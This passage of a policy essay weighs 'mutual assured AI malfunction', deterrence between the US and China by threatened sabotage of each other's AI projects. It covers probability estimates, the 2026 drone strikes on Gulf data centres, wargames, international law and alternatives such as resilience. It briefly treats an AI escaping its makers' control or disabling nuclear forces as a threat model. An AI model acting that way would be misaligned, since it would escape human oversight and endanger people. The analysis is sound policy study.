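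Hendrycks and Khoja point to factors that would raise H, including the danger of further escalation. Protecting a project would also take money and time from research, even if nobody attacked it. A state that ignored the warnings and hardened its data centres would reveal its intentions, giving others a stronger case for acting. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that MAIM would achieve nothing, but it is less reassuring about war, because a threat that hurts more than the loss of the project is also more likely to provoke retaliation.

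Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested the country might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats can work, but the policy could also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre. The RAND critics add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to the race itself, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments could turn to sabotage without any doctrine. But a government that planned for sabotage would have to set up access to its rival's systems in advance, and the rival might mistake those preparations for the start of an attack.

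### Which premises carry the conclusion?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank IAPS, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) will slow AI development. He gets this figure by multiplying his probabilities for three premises. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent). The second is that China, if it expects this, sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

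| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these estimates, MAIM is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed as to lead to a confrontation in which neither side has given way. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show which assumptions his conclusion depends on. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect China, the first premise loses most of its support. Lowering the probability of that premise from 70 to 20 per cent reduces the chance that MAIM works to 7 per cent.

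Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation, so doubts about the third premise also weaken the second. The expected American response therefore matters more than simply multiplying the premises' probabilities suggests. On the other hand, his second premise requires actual attacks, so it excludes MAIM's best outcome, in which a threat persuades Washington to slow down before anyone attacks.

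Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM is desirable. People who think an American project racing ahead would probably lose control of its AI might accept a greater risk of war to slow it, while people who think the AI would be safe, and fear nuclear war or Chinese influence more, would prefer to protect the project. The two views lead to opposite advice about security. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the strongest cyber defences, so that rivals can see into AI projects and stop them without bombing them. But defences weak enough to let a rival sabotage a model might also let the rival steal the weights, and criminals might get in too.

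### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates cloud region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian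 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Iranian state media said Iran targeted Amazon's data center in Bahrain because the company supported the US military (torre.news, *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military*, 2026). The US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The attacks did affect banks, payment systems, taxi apps and food delivery services. Analysts cited in Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) saw a new kind of war in which AI had made data centers strategic targets.

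The attacks show that a state with drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action, but they are much weaker evidence about MAIM. Iran was already at war and wanted to hurt a company that worked for its enemy. No evidence suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from developing more advanced AI, or that these sites were training frontier models. American AI companies could also keep training models at home while two sites in the Emirates were out of action. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities likewise took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, each might bomb the other's data centres even though neither had started the war over AI.

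Researchers have also studied the question with games. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND game in which participants played American officials facing a crisis over AGI. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes another game, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Teams playing governments sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI when they believe they are losing.

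These results support Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about a first-mover advantage raise the risk of attack, but they don show how likely an attack is. Players don't risk losing a real city if they misjudge a rival's response, and a game that begins with a race to transformative AI assumes answers to much of what real officials would argue about. Root's model has a similar limit, because mutual sabotage follows from the payoffs he assumes.

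### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this to mean that a state must wait for the attack to begin, but many governments accept that it may act against an imminent one. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed into New York, set the ship on fire and killed an American. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later argued that Britain had to show that its response was proportionate and that the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

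A rival's training run would not normally meet this test. Current law does not treat developing a powerful technology as an armed attack, and the rival's government would still have to decide to use the trained model in one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, write that states can consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war, and they expect norms to change once governments understand the danger.

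Most international lawyers reject preventive self-defence because it would excuse too many wars. Any state worried by a rival's growing power could decide for itself that force was justified. China and the United States could each use the doctrine to justify attacking the other's data centres. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general advised states with good arguments for preventive force to take them to the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat that is not yet imminent. But China and the United States can each veto such a decision.

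Critics of the *Caroline* test argue that it comes from an age when armies moved slowly enough to be seen coming. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy argued that states had to adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Some later lawyers have asked whether a state is facing its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. This is the most promising legal argument for using force to stop an intelligence recursion, since waiting might make defence impossible. But the state would still need evidence that its rival intended to attack, not just that it had the ability to. Governments have not always accepted last-chance arguments either. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

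Cyber sabotage falls under the same rules, but lawyers must first decide whether it counts as force. The *Tallinn Manual*, written by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre convened, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of an ordinary attack. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it damaged machinery, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to defend itself by force.

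An operation that spoiled a training run without breaking any equipment would probably not count as a use of force, but it could still be illegal. States may not coerce each other over matters, such as industrial policy, that each is free to decide for itself. Many governments also consider a damaging intrusion into another country's computers a violation of its sovereignty, though Britain denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule against this. A state can respond to an illegal act with limited measures that would otherwise be illegal, but a rival's lead in AI is not an illegal act. International law has no general ban on espionage, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own laws.

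Some of the threats on which MAIM depends could also be illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government that publicly promised to bomb any data centre running an intelligence recursion could therefore break the UN Charter just by making the threat. Threatening covert sabotage that stayed below the level of force would raise fewer legal problems, but might also do less to deter a determined rival.

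Once a war has begun, different rules govern which buildings an army may attack. A data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage, but the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. A data centre that serves both banks and an army is a hard case. Iran would have to show what its attacks on Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain achieved militarily, and justify using force in those countries at all.

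### Making an attack unattractive

In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack under three headings. A state can "protect and preempt", which makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond", which makes the consequences too severe for the attacker, or "reassure and reward", which makes peace more attractive than attacking.

Protection includes active defences, concealment and spare capacity. Unlike a threat, it doesn't depend on what anyone believes a government will do later. But the government or its companies have to pay in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they left unprotected. Private companies may also resist spending money on spare sites that they hope never to need. (The "preempt" part means attacking the rival's means of attack, which carries obvious dangers of its own.)

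Threatening to retaliate for sabotage can take fewer resources, but the rival has to believe the threat. Few people doubt that the United States would respond to a missile attack on its territory, but a response to a cyberattack that is hard to trace is less certain. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI projects in return may not be enough. A country that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Attacks that are easy to conceal may do less damage, though, which may make them less tempting.

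Reassurance is the hardest to arrange between Washington and Beijing, because each has long been suspicious of the other and can always find evidence for its suspicions. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also advises the US government not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Such restraint may have little effect, since AI companies raise money by promising enormous changes.

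These approaches can conflict, because a state cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mueller prefers measures that help with one aim without harming another, such as better ways to trace attacks. He also regards most protection as unthreatening, because strengthening a data centre doesn't help a state invade anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that extreme hardening would look like a bid for dominance. Which view is right depends on what the rival fears. A rival that fears an ordinary attack has no reason to object to a well-protected data centre, but one that fears the AI inside would lose its last means of stopping it.

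### Living through the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for protection. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also for RAND, treats resilience as part of competing well, not just as protection against attack.

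Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and strengthen its infrastructure and emergency services against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. In his view, MAIM misunderstands why nuclear deterrence worked. American and Soviet leaders held back because neither could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

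Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. An AI might design a drug quickly, for example, but someone would still have to test and manufacture it. No country would then gain complete control in a single moment, and an opponent would have time to adapt. He sees little sign that either government currently expects a sudden defeat, but he admits this could change if one important threshold appeared. Resilience would still be useful then, though it might not be enough. Spare data centres would not protect a country from a rival's AI that could disable its nuclear forces, or from one that had escaped its makers' control. MAIM has the most to offer in those cases, if a government could recognise them in time.

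Unlike sabotage, resilience helps even if the intelligence is wrong. Preparations for an attack on the power grid are also useful after a storm, while sabotaging a Chinese cloud service that turns out to be harmless would make an enemy without removing a threat.

### Shortening the dangerous period

Sarah Kreps argues for a faster, more open race in order to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

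Kreps also thinks that AGI itself could help governments avoid steps that neither side wants, by modeling how an opponent would react to a blockade or how sanctions would affect trade. Governments would need to share only some methods for testing their systems and comparing the forecasts, not the systems themselves. She assumes that the two sides would be open enough to observe each other's benchmark results and scale of training, and suggests that tracking compute and energy use could provide some of that openness.

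Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Kreps concedes that a country could be at a disadvantage if it opened its work while its rival stayed secret. If secrecy continued, going faster would give everyone less time to correct a mistake. Her timetable also looks slow now. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so the ambiguous period she wanted to shorten was long. If AGI is only a few years away, governments may get the speed she wanted without having done anything to become more open. She also acknowledges that two governments using similar AI systems to forecast a crisis might make the same errors.

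### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies set standards for making military AI recognisable. If observers could tell military systems from civilian ones, governments would have less reason to suspect every commercial data centre and would be more likely to agree on limits to military systems.

Companies might join if governments paid more for systems that met the standard, excluded other suppliers from valuable markets, and helped with the cost of complying. A smaller group is also easier to organise than a treaty among nearly 200 countries. But the members would have to include Chinese companies, and the United States has spent years trying to keep its best technology from several of them. A standard for weapons would also do little to prevent an intelligence recursion, which MAIM's supporters fear most, since one could take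 place in an entirely civilian laboratory. The proposal would be more useful against mistakes about drones and missiles than against a race to superintelligence.

### Where US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese also complained about US technology restrictions. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. In July 2025 the two governments published AI plans within days of each other. President Trump's plan focused on winning the race, while China's called for international cooperation and came with a proposal for a new world AI organisation.

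The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, says both documents wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. It also argues that China is behind in important areas and would gain from an agreement that slowed everybody else while it caught up. The first point is a real obstacle to a treaty. The second depends on whether China could cheat undetected, so it supports better verification as much as avoiding talks.

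The two presidents' meetings in 2026 do not seem to have changed much. The dispute over distillation intensified again weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the US rule on rented chips followed in November. In a December analysis, Rhodium Group still treated a Chinese slowdown as something the United States had yet to secure.

A narrower agreement might be achievable. India and Pakistan signed a pact in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of the sites every January despite repeated fighting. Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects could take a similar form, covering the largest civilian data centres. Neither government would need to show the other a model or reveal what its chips were calculating. A missile strike would be an obvious violation, but covert sabotage would be harder to prove because training runs also fail by accident.
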